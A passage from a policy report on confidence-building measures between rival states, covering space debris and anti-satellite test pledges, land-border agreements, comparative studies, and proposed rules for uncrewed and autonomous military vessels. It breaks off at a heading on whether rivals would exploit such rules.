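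Commercial operators have a more basic problem, which is finding the right person to contact. Josef Koller, who oversaw space safety for Amazon's constellation, estimated that about 1,500 working satellites passed through its orbits and that Amazon had contact details for the operators of only half of them. When his team telephoned one Korean operator, the person who answered thought the call was about a parcel. Peng Zhang of GalaxySpace, a Chinese company, also complained of not knowing whom to call, though he wanted a code of conduct and the Americans wanted a contact list.

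China has cooperated on collisions, but not on all its debris. The number of Chinese rocket stages in orbits that will last longer than 25 years has grown as the country launches its satellite constellations, and some have broken up. At the same Sydney conference, China's deputy space chief said his country supported rules for removing spacecraft at the end of their lives, but he did not discuss the rocket stages.

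### Four destroyed satellites and a pledge

On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, with a missile. The collision, about 860 kilometres up, left more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Most were in orbit more than a decade later, and they still caused close approaches to other satellites in 2025. Under the inter-agency guidelines, operators were already supposed to avoid deliberate break-ups that leave long-lived debris. China's space agency belonged to the committee that wrote the guidelines, but the Chinese military destroyed the satellite anyway.

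The United States shot down a failing spy satellite in February 2008 and said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. It announced the plan a week ahead. It fired when the satellite had sunk to about 250 kilometres, so the tracked fragments fell within two years. India chose a similar height, about 280 kilometres, for its test in March 2019 and said it did so to limit debris. Some fragments flew much higher than the target, and the last tracked pieces took about three years to come down.

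In November 2021, Russia destroyed a defunct satellite at an altitude of about 480 kilometres, leaving more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, sheltered in their capsules. The debris caused a surge in re-entries that peaked in 2022 (ESA, 2025).

In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from Earth. By the end of 2023, 36 other countries had made the same commitment, including Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and every member of the European Union. In December 2022, 155 states voted for a UN resolution calling on all countries to join. Nine voted against it, including China and Russia, and nine abstained, including India. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites, only the United States has made the pledge.

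China and Russia argue that the pledge suits a country that has already shown that its weapon works. The pledge allows the United States to keep and improve its missiles, and it leaves out other means of attack, such as jamming, lasers and satellites that approach their targets in orbit. China and Russia want a binding treaty, which they first proposed in 2008, that would ban placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. The United States objects that their draft has no verification and would still let states build and test ground-based missiles. India also says it prefers a binding treaty.

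Both criticisms have some merit. The pledge covers a narrow act, but that act creates lasting debris and nobody can hide it. Almost all the countries that joined had no such weapon to test, so they gave up little. The United States gave up more, though it had gone 14 years without destroying a satellite and could test its interceptors in other ways.

No government appears to have destroyed a satellite in this way from 2022 to 2025. ESA's figures imply that two of the 90 break-ups in the ten years to the end of 2025 were deliberate, which matches the Indian and Russian tests. But 11 years passed between the American and Indian shots, when there was no pledge, so four years without a shot are weak evidence that the pledge works.

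### What radars and telescopes can show

A satellite's path is hard to hide. Ground radars track objects in low orbit, and telescopes track higher ones by reflected sunlight. Observers can use repeated measurements to calculate an object's orbit, notice when it manoeuvres, and estimate when it will fall. After a break-up, they can trace the fragments back to a common time and place. American officials disclosed China's 2007 anti-satellite test several days before Beijing acknowledged it.

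Outsiders can observe satellites without the owners' permission. ESA combines American tracking data with a Russian catalogue, so it does not depend on one government's account. It prefers to observe satellites rather than ask their owners about them, partly because some owners would not answer. Incidents at sea are harder to reconstruct because each navy usually holds its own video.

Observers still cannot tell whether operators are following some of the debris rules. Draining leftover fuel or manoeuvring to avoid a collision can look like an ordinary change of orbit. Observers may also take months to identify each satellite after a rocket releases dozens together.

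Intent is even harder to observe. In early 2020, two Russian satellites followed an American spy satellite closely enough for the United States to complain. That July, one of them released an object at high speed. The American and British governments called this a weapons test, while Russia said it was inspecting its own equipment. Outside observers could track the objects, but the tracks were consistent with both accounts.

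In January 2022, the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the geostationary ring. The debris guidelines encourage this kind of clean-up, but the same capability could be used to remove a rival's working satellite. The United States also sends inspection satellites close to foreign ones. No agreement sets a distance to keep or signals to give in orbit, as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement does for warships. Software is a harder problem because outsiders cannot track it as they can a satellite's orbit.

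### Self-interest or respect for the rules?

The harm that debris does to everyone only partly explains compliance. It gives all operators a reason to want the rules, but gives each one much less reason to follow them. An operator pays for all the fuel used to bring down its satellite, while the benefit is spread among everyone who uses that orbit for the next century. Self-interest of this kind would lead to a good deal of cheating, which is roughly what ESA finds among the largest satellites.

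States and companies comply better with voluntary rules when they benefit from doing so themselves. A company with thousands of satellites at one height would have to fly them through any debris it left there. Geostationary operators share one narrow ring and often want to put a replacement where the old satellite was, so they have a reason to move the old one away. A collision warning protects the sender's own satellite within days, and a launch notice protects the sender within minutes from retaliation for a supposed attack. China's conduct fits this pattern well. It has begun to send collision warnings while leaving more rocket stages in long-lived orbits.

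Norms have probably mattered too, mostly by giving everyone the same standard. Engineers could use the 25-year limit to work out how much fuel to set aside, and regulators could write it into licences, after which compliance was no longer entirely voluntary. India's choice of a low-altitude target in 2019 also suggests that criticism of China's test had some effect on how governments tested, though it did not stop them.

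Comparing countries that enforce the limits through licences with those that do not would help separate these causes. ESA could supply much of the evidence, but it deliberately leaves out of its report who owns each satellite.

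## Which measures have held between rivals, and why those?

Rivals have adopted nearly all the measures tried at sea, over hotlines, in cyberspace and in space, but they have obeyed far fewer when relations were bad. For most of the measures, nobody can show that incidents became rarer or milder.

| Measure | Adopted? | Used? | Obeyed in bad times? | Fewer or milder incidents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
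| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Yes | Regularly | Mostly | Probably |
| US-China rules for ships and aircraft (1998–2015) | Yes | On and off | No | For a while at most |
| Moscow-Washington leaders' hotline (1963) | Yes | Dozens of times | Yes | Perhaps, in 1967 |
| India-Pakistan military hotline (1971) | Yes | Weekly | Not in 2022, but in 2025 | Helped to carry out a ceasefire |
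| US-China defence line (2008) | Yes | Rarely | No | Perhaps once, in 2020 |
| US-Russian air safety line for Syria (2015) | Yes | Often | Mostly | Probably |
| US-Russian cyber links (2013) | Yes | In 2016 | Russia replied | No sign of it |
| OSCE cyber measures (2013–16) | Yes | Regular meetings | Meetings continued | Unknown |
| UN cyber norms (2015) | Yes | Mostly in debates | No | No sign of it |
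| US-China pledge on commercial hacking (2015) | Yes | Not applicable | Not for long | For two or three years |
| UN cyber contact directory (2024) | By two-thirds of states | Mostly in tests | Disputed | Unknown |
| US-Soviet missile launch notices (1988) | Yes | Regularly | Yes | Plausible but unproven |
| Space debris guidelines (2002–07) | Widely | Yes | Unevenly | Somewhat |
| Hague Code on launches (2002) | By 145 states | Unevenly | Russia stopped in 2008 | Unknown |
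| Satellite collision warnings (from 2009) | Widely | Yes | Increasingly | Probably |
| Pledge against anti-satellite missile tests (2022) | By 37 states | Not applicable | So far | Too early to tell |

The launch notices, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and the Syria deconfliction line have the best records, and each survived at least one period of open hostility.

### Four cases on land

Armies are a harder test of confidence-building measures than ships or satellites, because a state that masses troops near a border may want the territory on the other side.

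The Stockholm rules of 1986 grew into the Vienna Document, which European and North American states first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011. Members exchange data on their forces every year, announce exercises with 9,000 or more troops, and accept a few inspections at short notice. Under Chapter III, a state worried about unusual troop movements can ask for an explanation, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the worried state can call a meeting with the other state, and then a meeting of all members.

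Ukraine asked Russia several times through the OSCE to explain its military activity. In 2014, Russia failed to give detailed information, according to an American statement quoted in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine triggers risk reduction measure through OSCE*. After another request in April 2021, European Union members drew up recommendations that Moscow never followed, Ukraine's envoy said in Ukrinform's *Russia demonstrates total disregard for OSCE principles*. Ukraine asked again on 11 February 2022, when Russia had well over 100,000 troops near its border. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) said at the time that Kyiv was unlikely to get a substantive answer.

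Russia replied on 14 February that it was not conducting any significant activity that required notice and so would not attend consultations, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. The head of its delegation in Vienna told TASS that the troop movements were regular combat training. Neither statement answered Ukraine's question, because Chapter III covers movements that alarm a neighbour, whether or not they are part of an exercise that a state must announce. Members held their joint meeting on 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, and it lasted a little over two hours (OSCE, 2022).

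Belarus did come to talks when Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia asked about an unscheduled joint exercise with Russia on its territory. Lithuania thanked it for its willingness to engage, in a statement published by the OSCE (2022). Ten days after that meeting, Russian troops who had come to Belarus for the exercise marched on Kyiv. The procedure had produced one refusal and one conversation, and neither gave an honest account of what the troops were for. Other governments learned little from it, because satellite photographs had already shown the build-up and Washington was openly predicting an attack.

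The Open Skies Treaty was binding, but it served the same purpose as the voluntary measures and gave its members better information than written answers. From 2002 its members, eventually 34 of them, could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and share the photographs. They made more than 1,500 flights. The United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, as HCSS (2024), a Dutch think tank, records. Washington complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. After the US withdrawal, Moscow objected that America's allies could still photograph Russia and pass the pictures to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The flights had always mattered less to the United States, which has excellent satellites, than to European states with few or none. Washington could therefore leave without losing much information,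 and its departure removed most of Russia's reason to stay.

India and China have never agreed where their Himalayan border runs. In several agreements signed from 1993 onwards, they promised to respect the line that separates the areas each army controls, to limit forces and exercises near it, and not to open fire within two kilometres of it. They also disagree about where that line runs, so patrols from both armies enter the same valleys. In the spring of 2020, the two armies confronted each other at several points. Senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed to pull back, but on 15 June their soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley. India lost 20 soldiers, and China later acknowledged four deaths.

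The ban on firearms held that night and probably saved lives. But both governments sent tens of thousands of extra troops despite the agreed limits, and that September soldiers fired warning shots, the first shots on the border in 45 years. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) reports that some Indians consider the agreements nearly meaningless because both sides now regularly violate them, and warns that a breach of one rule can lead states to abandon others. The two governments agreed on new patrol arrangements in October 2024. The ban on shooting may have lasted longer than the limits on troops because it protected soldiers on both sides, while the limits would have stopped either army from reinforcing ground it wanted to hold.

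India and Pakistan have kept up a much smaller promise. They signed an agreement on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations and to exchange lists of them every 1 January. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992 (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities*, 2026). The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row (News On AIR, *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement*, 2026). It went ahead even though relations had been frozen since the fighting of May 2025 (RNA Media, *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties*, 2026).

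The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange are confidential, and nobody inspects the sites. Each government reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. Neither country is known to have attacked the other's nuclear sites in 1999 or 2025, but fear of retaliation and radioactive fallout would be enough to explain this. The exchange does well on adoption, use and observance during crises, but its effect on the fighting is unknown.

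### Why peace is weak evidence

States often sign agreements when their relations are already improving, and observers may then credit the agreement with the improvement. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, wrote that confidence-building measures played an essential role in improving relations between East and West during the Cold War. But better relations in the later 1980s also made the strongest measures possible, so the two effects are hard to separate. The Observer Research Foundation's *Confidence Building Measures And Norm Diffusion In South Asia* (2021) describes the same difficulty in that region and therefore assesses only whether states implement the measures.

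The bias can also make agreements look less effective than they are. If states put the most work into agreements with the rivals they are most likely to fight, a simple comparison will show wars breaking out despite the best agreements.

A war that did not happen leaves no record, and a long peace is weaker evidence that a measure worked than it seems. Suppose two rivals have a 1 in 200 chance each year of going to war by accident, and a measure cuts this to 1 in 400. Over 50 years, the chance of no such war is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 78 percent, without the measure, and 0.9975⁵⁰, or about 88 percent, with it. Half a century of peace would be only slightly more likely if the measure worked than if it did nothing. The archives don't make up for this. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that historians have few documents from key states such as the Soviet Union.

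Researchers can learn more from smaller, more frequent events, such as collisions or late notices, and from what happens to them when relations worsen. A measure can work without ending friction over the activity it covers. *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024) finds that military exercises remained a point of conflict in Cold War Europe despite the rules on announcing them.

### What comparative studies have found

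*Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, is the largest collection of cases. It lists 303 measures among 125 pairs of rival states from 1945 to 2006: 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations. It includes only formal agreements, so the pledge against anti-satellite tests would not qualify. The researchers scored each measure from one to five by how effective they expected it to be, on the theory that a promise is more convincing the heavier the burden on the state that makes it. A single exchange of information scores one, regular exchanges score three, and verified limits on behaviour score four.

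These scores are based on the agreements' texts, not on what states did afterwards, and the dataset mostly omits withdrawals. The scores are a poor guide to which agreements lasted. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which capped tanks and other heavy weapons and provided for inspections, scores four, but Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea scores only three, and it was still in force when Russia left the CFE Treaty. A more demanding promise may be a better sign of good intentions when a state makes it, but the state also has more to gain by dropping it later.

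*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* measures the outcomes of binding limits on forces, not of confidence-building measures. It covers 22 agreements made between 1919 and 2015 and scores each mainly by how long it lasted and whether its members went to war. Thirteen succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed. The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions go with success or failure in small samples. Agreements that capped the national forces of rival great powers tended to fail when no outside body administered them, as the naval treaties of the 1930s did. Agreements that restricted forces in only one place, such as the Svalbard islands or the Turkish Straits, lasted even between great powers.

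The study covers only 22 cases, so a few debatable scores could change the result. It counts the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia as a full success, although Russian troops remain in two Georgian regions. It also gives that ceasefire and the failed Minsk agreements for eastern Ukraine the same values on all four conditions it examines, so those conditions cannot explain why one failed and the other did not.

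The best answer to the worry about bias comes from research on ceasefires. *Peace Time* (Fortna, 2018) examines truces between states after the Second World War and estimates how likely each was to break down over time. Stronger agreements made peace last longer, even after allowing for other influences, including how decisive the war had been, how destructive it had been and how strong the two sides were. Demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, outside guarantees and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped, while agreements that dealt only with arms control did not. States also put more effort into agreements in the hardest cases, so the results can't simply reflect strong agreements between states that would have stayed at peace anyway. However, ceasefires follow wars, while most of the measures in the table are supposed to work before one starts. The joint commissions are the closest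 match to those measures, since they resemble the yearly naval reviews under the 1972 agreement.

In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political scientist Vaynman questions whether states sign agreements when relations are improving. Rivals have made about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, by a broad definition that includes steps against accidental war. Vaynman argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country leaves its rival unsure what it now wants. Rivals that used to cooperate informally then sign a light written agreement as a hedge. Rivals that expected each other to cheat may take a chance on a deal, but only with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman tested the idea on agreements from 1816 to 2007 in a 2014 dissertation with the same title. The dissertation found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling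 for other causes.

The Stockholm inspections of 1986 fit this account at least as well as the usual story of warming relations, since Western governments did not yet know how far Gorbachev would go. The theory explains when rivals sign and how much monitoring they choose, but not whether they will still comply ten years later.

### What the durable measures have in common

Measures that lasted usually gave each side something it wanted even from an enemy, as the Syria line and the launch notices did. But confusion and embarrassment can outweigh even an urgent benefit. In 2022, India had a strong interest in warning Pakistan about its stray missile, yet took two days to acknowledge the launch.

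Measures also seem more likely to hold when they expose few secrets. Vaynman points out that inspectors may learn things outside the scope of an agreement that would be useful in a later war. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, cites research suggesting that unfriendly states may well exchange cyber doctrines but are unlikely to let one another observe cyber exercises. But European armies admitted foreign inspectors for more than three decades after Stockholm, and China's defence ministry refused the American call after the balloon was shot down, even though answering a telephone reveals only what the speaker chooses to tell. The Atlantic Council suggests that China should have less to fear from openness as it grows stronger. So far China's behaviour is mixed, with more warnings about satellites but no steady improvement in its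 use of the military hotlines.

Rules about visible conduct, such as a dangerous pass at sea or the destruction of a satellite, are in theory easier to enforce because other states can detect a breach, but detection doesn't give them a way to punish it. Russia's build-up around Ukraine was among the most closely photographed troop movements in history, yet Moscow denied that it was significant. India and Pakistan have exchanged their lists for 35 years even though neither can check that the other's is complete.

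Anthony wants professional officers to play a central part, because they have sometimes agreed on practical warnings and safety rules when their governments were on very bad terms. Regular use of the 1972 agreement seems to have helped the US and Soviet navies. But Indian and Chinese officers also met regularly, and their commanders had agreed to pull back nine days before the deaths at Galwan. Officers can work out how to carry out a policy of restraint, but their governments have to choose that policy.

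The last possible explanation is that the measures were insulated from politics. The 1972 reviews were private, and the launch notices outlived New START because they rested on a separate agreement. CNAS argues that China treats military contacts as a reward for less hostile American behaviour, and such contacts stop when they would be most useful. The nuclear lists fit this explanation poorly, because diplomats hand them over in the two capitals and both governments announce it to the press, yet the practice has survived every crisis since 1992. A political channel can evidently last if neither government wants to be blamed for ending it.

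None of these conditions explains every case, and the failures have more in common than the successes. In most failures, one government wanted what the measure was meant to prevent. Russia wanted freedom to prepare an attack in 2022, China wants American patrols to feel risky, and intelligence services want secret access to foreign networks. India's silence in 2022 and the large satellites left in crowded orbits are exceptions. Nobody wanted those dangers, but embarrassment or expense was enough to stop governments and companies from acting. Rivals therefore seem most likely to keep a measure when neither gains from the danger it addresses and when complying exposes few secrets, costs little money and causes little embarrassment.

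### Do they work only when least needed?

Sceptics will see this as a concession. The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control will not agree to it, while those that can agree hardly need it. In an August paper that draws on Gray, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical. It also complains that Washington keeps respecting agreements long after its opponents have stopped, to protect the arms control process. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to change the world order, so they have little interest in the stability that American negotiators hope to strengthen.

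These critics are writing about arms control, but the Vienna Document supports their argument better than most treaties do. Its procedure for unusual troop movements worked well enough until a government planned a large war, and then it failed completely. Miotto, who favours confidence-building measures, also thinks states need some trust before they can negotiate them effectively.

Many of these measures require much less than arms control does, so a government loses little if its rival stops complying. The naval reviews of the early 1980s and the Syria deconfliction line worked even while relations were terrible. Fortna also found that states work hardest on agreements in the most dangerous cases, which counts against the idea that they make agreements only when it is easy.

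Neither side wanted a war in those cases, so fear of the other's weapons might have kept the peace even without an agreement. But these measures exist for rivals who don't want to fight and might do so anyway, so their value depends on how often such wars begin. CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have started by accident, though there have been close calls, and expects a higher risk between the United States and China because each might gain a great deal by striking first. If the risk is real but small, a measure that takes little effort and removes part of it is worth having. CNAS also warns that, in a crisis, one side may treat a broken promise as grounds for escalating, which is a reason to prefer narrow promises that both governments expect to keep.

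## Can the rules for encounters at sea and in the air cover uncrewed and autonomous systems?

On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 surveillance drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The pilots dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it. One fighter then struck its propeller, and its remote operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had entered a zone that Russia had closed because of the war in Ukraine. Three days later, the Russian defence ministry announced awards for the pilots.

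The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was still in force between the two countries, but it defines aircraft as manned craft, so it did not protect the MQ-9. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the same flying would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. International aviation law offered little more protection, because it obliges military pilots to show due regard for the safety of civil aircraft, and the MQ-9 was a military aircraft.

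China's seizure of an American underwater glider in December 2016 exposed a similar gap. Chinese sailors lifted the glider out of the South China Sea about 50 nautical miles from Subic Bay in the Philippines, while the American survey ship that had launched it was trying to retrieve it. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object that might endanger shipping. It returned the glider five days later.

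Under the 2014 US-China memorandum on encounters at sea, neither side should salvage the other's military vessels without consent. But the memorandum defines military vessels by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship has a crew and a commanding officer. Founders Pledge, a charity that funds work on the subject, notes in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that this definition seems to exclude uncrewed craft. When China seized a US underwater glider in 2016, Washington argued that the glider had sovereign immunity, meaning that no other state may seize it. That claim rests on general international law, not on the memorandum.

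Better definitions would close both gaps but might not have changed either outcome, because the Russian pilots and the Chinese sailors acted deliberately. CNAS concludes in its 2024 report on uncrewed systems that confidence-building measures probably would not have saved the MQ-9. New rules have a better chance of preventing collisions and misunderstandings that neither side wants.

### The Autonomous Incidents Agreement

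In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre put forward an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement as an idea to examine, not as a recommendation. They described what it might contain but did not draft a text.

Its core would be rules for how autonomous craft behave when they meet foreign forces, mainly at sea and in the air. The rules would cover outward behaviour, because a rival can watch a vessel's course but not read its code. States would write the rules down so that everyone knew what to expect, though the agreement would not have to be legally binding.

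Under further provisions, governments could tell one another when they planned to send autonomous craft into disputed areas. Their militaries would consult about any questions that arose, possibly with a hotline for incidents still under way.

Horowitz and Scharre suggest a "shoot-second posture", in which an autonomous craft fires only after it has been fired on. A country could announce this rule without waiting for an agreement. If every country followed it, no autonomous craft would start an exchange of fire, provided the software worked and could recognise an attack.

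Horowitz and Scharre also discuss two measures that could accompany the agreement. Militaries could mark autonomous craft with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts, and governments could declare some areas off-limits to them. Demilitarised zones and airliner routes are the easier cases. They also mention other countries' exclusive economic zones, but the United States would probably refuse, because a ban there would give China part of the restriction it has failed to obtain for crewed ships.

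Ideally, the rules would be self-enforcing, so that any side that broke them would hurt itself. Drivers keep to one side of the road for this reason. In war, an army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death.

One precedent is prize law, which European states developed over several centuries to govern the capture of ships in wartime. Warships and privateers (private ships with a licence to attack enemy trade) spent long periods out of contact with their governments, so states needed rules on which ships captains could attack and how to treat the crews. In the First World War, submarines could obey those rules only by surfacing, which left them open to attack, and Germany abandoned the rules for unrestricted submarine warfare. An agreement on autonomous craft could fail in the same way if, for example, it required frequent radio replies from vessels that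 depend on silence to stay hidden.

The idea has had some support in China. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for US-China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, citing the 1972 agreement as a model, but his article did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

### Amending the rules that already exist

In the 2024 CNAS report, Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, proposes starting from rules that the United States and China have already accepted. He treats remotely piloted and autonomous craft together. The two differ in their software, which nobody can inspect from a distance, and a remotely piloted vessel may switch to autonomous control when an enemy jams its radio link.

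Under the 2014 memorandum, commanders should not shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at its crew. According to Shugart, it contains nothing about blinding an uncrewed vessel's cameras or jamming its controls. It also assumes that both ships can talk on the usual radio frequencies. The 2015 annex on aircraft is unclear about how uncrewed aircraft should avoid collisions. The 2014 multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea does not count uncrewed vessels as warships.

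Shugart proposes to close these gaps in three steps. The United States would begin by declaring that it will apply the existing rules to its own uncrewed craft, preferably together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then ask China for small amendments that bring uncrewed craft into the current texts. Only after that would it seek a fuller agreement, which would include:

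- radio frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft could reach uncrewed ones;
- a ban on blinding their navigation sensors or interfering with their control links;
- a way to announce that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under control;
- areas where uncrewed craft would operate only without weapons;
- a ban on carrying nuclear weapons aboard them.

Shugart doesn't expect either government to accept permanent exclusion zones for armed craft in disputed waters. Instead, one or both militaries would announce zones when tension rose. A rival could see whether uncrewed vessels stayed out of a zone, but often couldn't tell whether those inside it were armed.

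He wants rules about things the other side can check, such as a craft's position, movements, lights and broadcasts. His CNAS report lists several things outsiders usually cannot check, including whether software or a person is steering, when the craft will use force, and whether it carries a nuclear weapon. The proposed nuclear ban therefore does not meet his own standard. An expert he interviewed also warned that the ban could conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

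*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that nuclear-armed uncrewed craft could also make war less likely. A submarine that can stay at sea for many months is hard to destroy in a surprise attack, which could reassure a country with few nuclear weapons. But the paper expects most governments to avoid such craft if they think they would lose some control over the weapons. The main exception is Russia, which has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon that a US-China ban would not cover. Washington and Beijing would probably give up little by agreeing to the ban, because neither is known to have such a weapon.

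Either side could also exempt its uncrewed craft from all the measures except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it wished. This would make the agreement easier for both militaries to sign, but it would let them drop the rules just as a crisis began. Unlike a secret violation, a public exemption would at least give the other side some warning.

### What the exercise found

CNAS tested these proposals at a workshop in Washington in 2023. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomats, academics and staff from leading AI companies. Founders Pledge had given CNAS $100,000 for the project, and another fund that it advised had given the same amount. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the years before.

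Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who studies wargames, ran the exercise. It was set in 2030, with China holding live-fire drills around the disputed Spratly Islands and the United States sending an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides had deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft at sea and in the air. The organisers told each group of players that a different set of confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis, to compare how the groups behaved.

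Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the players concluded the United States and its allies should adopt the safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then broke them. Shugart told the publication that the United States would concede little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. Collisions can still happen when only one side follows the rules, but they are more likely when neither does.

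The exercise was less encouraging about crises. Shugart writes that the measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, when both governments might deliberately use uncrewed craft to pressure each other. Destroying a drone could be a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, more serious than a protest but less serious than killing sailors. Governments that value this option may not want rules that take it away.

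A single workshop can show how experienced people reason about a measure, but not how often it would prevent a war. These players seem to have valued the rules mainly as a way to prevent accidents before a crisis. Shugart also acknowledges that an American declaration might make Beijing more suspicious, since Washington would be writing the rules first.

### Civilian rules for ships without crews

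Most naval agreements rely on the collision regulations of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. These regulations assume that people are aboard. For example, they require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, and lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones meet this requirement. Shugart thinks the regulations need changes to their terms, their rules on lights, sound signals and distress signals, and their requirements for masters and remote operators.

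In May 2026 the IMO adopted a separate safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The voluntary code took effect on 1 July, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Under the code, the master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when working from an office on land. Governments will now try out the code, and the IMO plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would apply from January 2032.

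That schedule may slip. When Shugart wrote in early 2024, the IMO expected the voluntary code in 2025 and the mandatory one in 2028. Several delegations have called even 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report Of The Maritime Safety Committee On Its 111Th Session*. The committee also ran out of time to plan the trial phase and postponed that work to its December 2026 meeting.

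The adopted text, which IMO published as an annex to the report, deals with several of the problems that navies face. A ship must have a simple override, independent of the navigation system, that lets people take control immediately. Only one place may control the ship at a time. If the connection to shore becomes too weak, the ship must be able to enter a "fallback state", a safe condition that its designers have planned. Remote operations centres must keep records in tamper-proof storage, which would make incidents easier to reconstruct.

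Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that the code excludes warships, as does the main treaty on ship safety. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman also finds a tension between the code's definition of an autonomous ship as one that operates without human intervention and its requirement for human oversight. A navy that adopted the code would have to decide how much oversight is possible for a vessel that may lose contact for days.

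The civilian code could still help navies indirectly. Governments can work together on cargo ships more easily than on warships. China wrote the draft certificates that the IMO's working group used as its starting point, and Russia proposed edits to the code and reported on its own autonomous ships. If the code becomes mandatory, American, Chinese and Russian engineers will design civilian ships to the same standard, and the three countries' navies could adopt parts of it without appearing to give in to one another.

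### An autonomous vessel meets a destroyer

Suppose an American autonomous vessel is crossing the South China Sea with a closed container on its deck that might hold sonar equipment or missiles. A Chinese destroyer approaches from the vessel's starboard (right) side, and their courses will cross.

| Event | What the rules require | What the destroyer's crew can observe | What remains ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
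| The two courses cross | Under the collision regulations, the American vessel gives way early and the destroyer holds its course and speed | Whether and when the vessel turns | Whether a late turn is a fault, a slow radio link or a provocation |
| The destroyer follows closely and calls by radio | The 2014 rules call for safe distances and standard signals but leave out uncrewed vessels; Shugart would include them | Whether anyone replies | Whether silence means a broken link or an order not to answer |
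| The destroyer's crew dazzles the vessel's cameras or jams its link | The 2014 memorandum protects people from lasers; Shugart would protect sensors and links too | Whether the vessel stops or changes course | Whether it is entering a fallback state or carrying on with its mission |
| Chinese sailors try to seize the vessel | The 2014 memorandum discourages salvage without consent, if the vessel counts as military; under a shoot-second rule, the vessel fires only after an attack | Any visible weapons, and whether they move | What the container holds, and whether the software treats a seizure as an attack |

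The crossing is the easiest part because a well-programmed vessel and a competent captain would make the same turn, so the destroyer's crew doesn't need to know whether software or a person is in control. If the vessel makes a large turn early, the crew can see within minutes that it is following the rules. A human captain might also drift out of position or turn late, so one poor manoeuvre would not prove that the software was faulty.

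Radio silence from an uncrewed vessel is harder to interpret. A remote operator could answer for the vessel, but only if the link works and the operator is free to talk. The software could send a standard reply with the vessel's identity and intended course, but the Chinese captain still would not know why it was there.

A lost link creates the most difficult signalling problem. Under the collision regulations, a vessel "not under command", meaning one that cannot manoeuvre properly, shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. An autonomous vessel that has lost contact may still steer well, so this signal would mislead the destroyer's crew, who need to know that nobody can recall the vessel or give it new orders. Shugart's signal for a craft that has "gone rogue" would fill part of this gap, but a vessel may not detect a fault in its own software, and its owner cannot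 always detect one from shore.

The two navies would therefore need at least two new signals. One would mean that the vessel had lost contact but was following a known plan, such as stopping or heading home. The other would mean that its owner no longer trusted it. The owner should be able to send this second signal separately, through a channel between the two militaries.

The shoot-second rule is least clear where a mistake could kill people. Sailors who board a vessel to remove it have not fired at it, but its owner might regard the boarding as an attack. If the American software fired on a boat's crew, Beijing would face a far more serious incident than the theft of a machine. Any agreement that allows armed autonomous vessels would have to state plainly that they must not fire on people who are only trying to seize them.

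### Would rivals exploit the rules?

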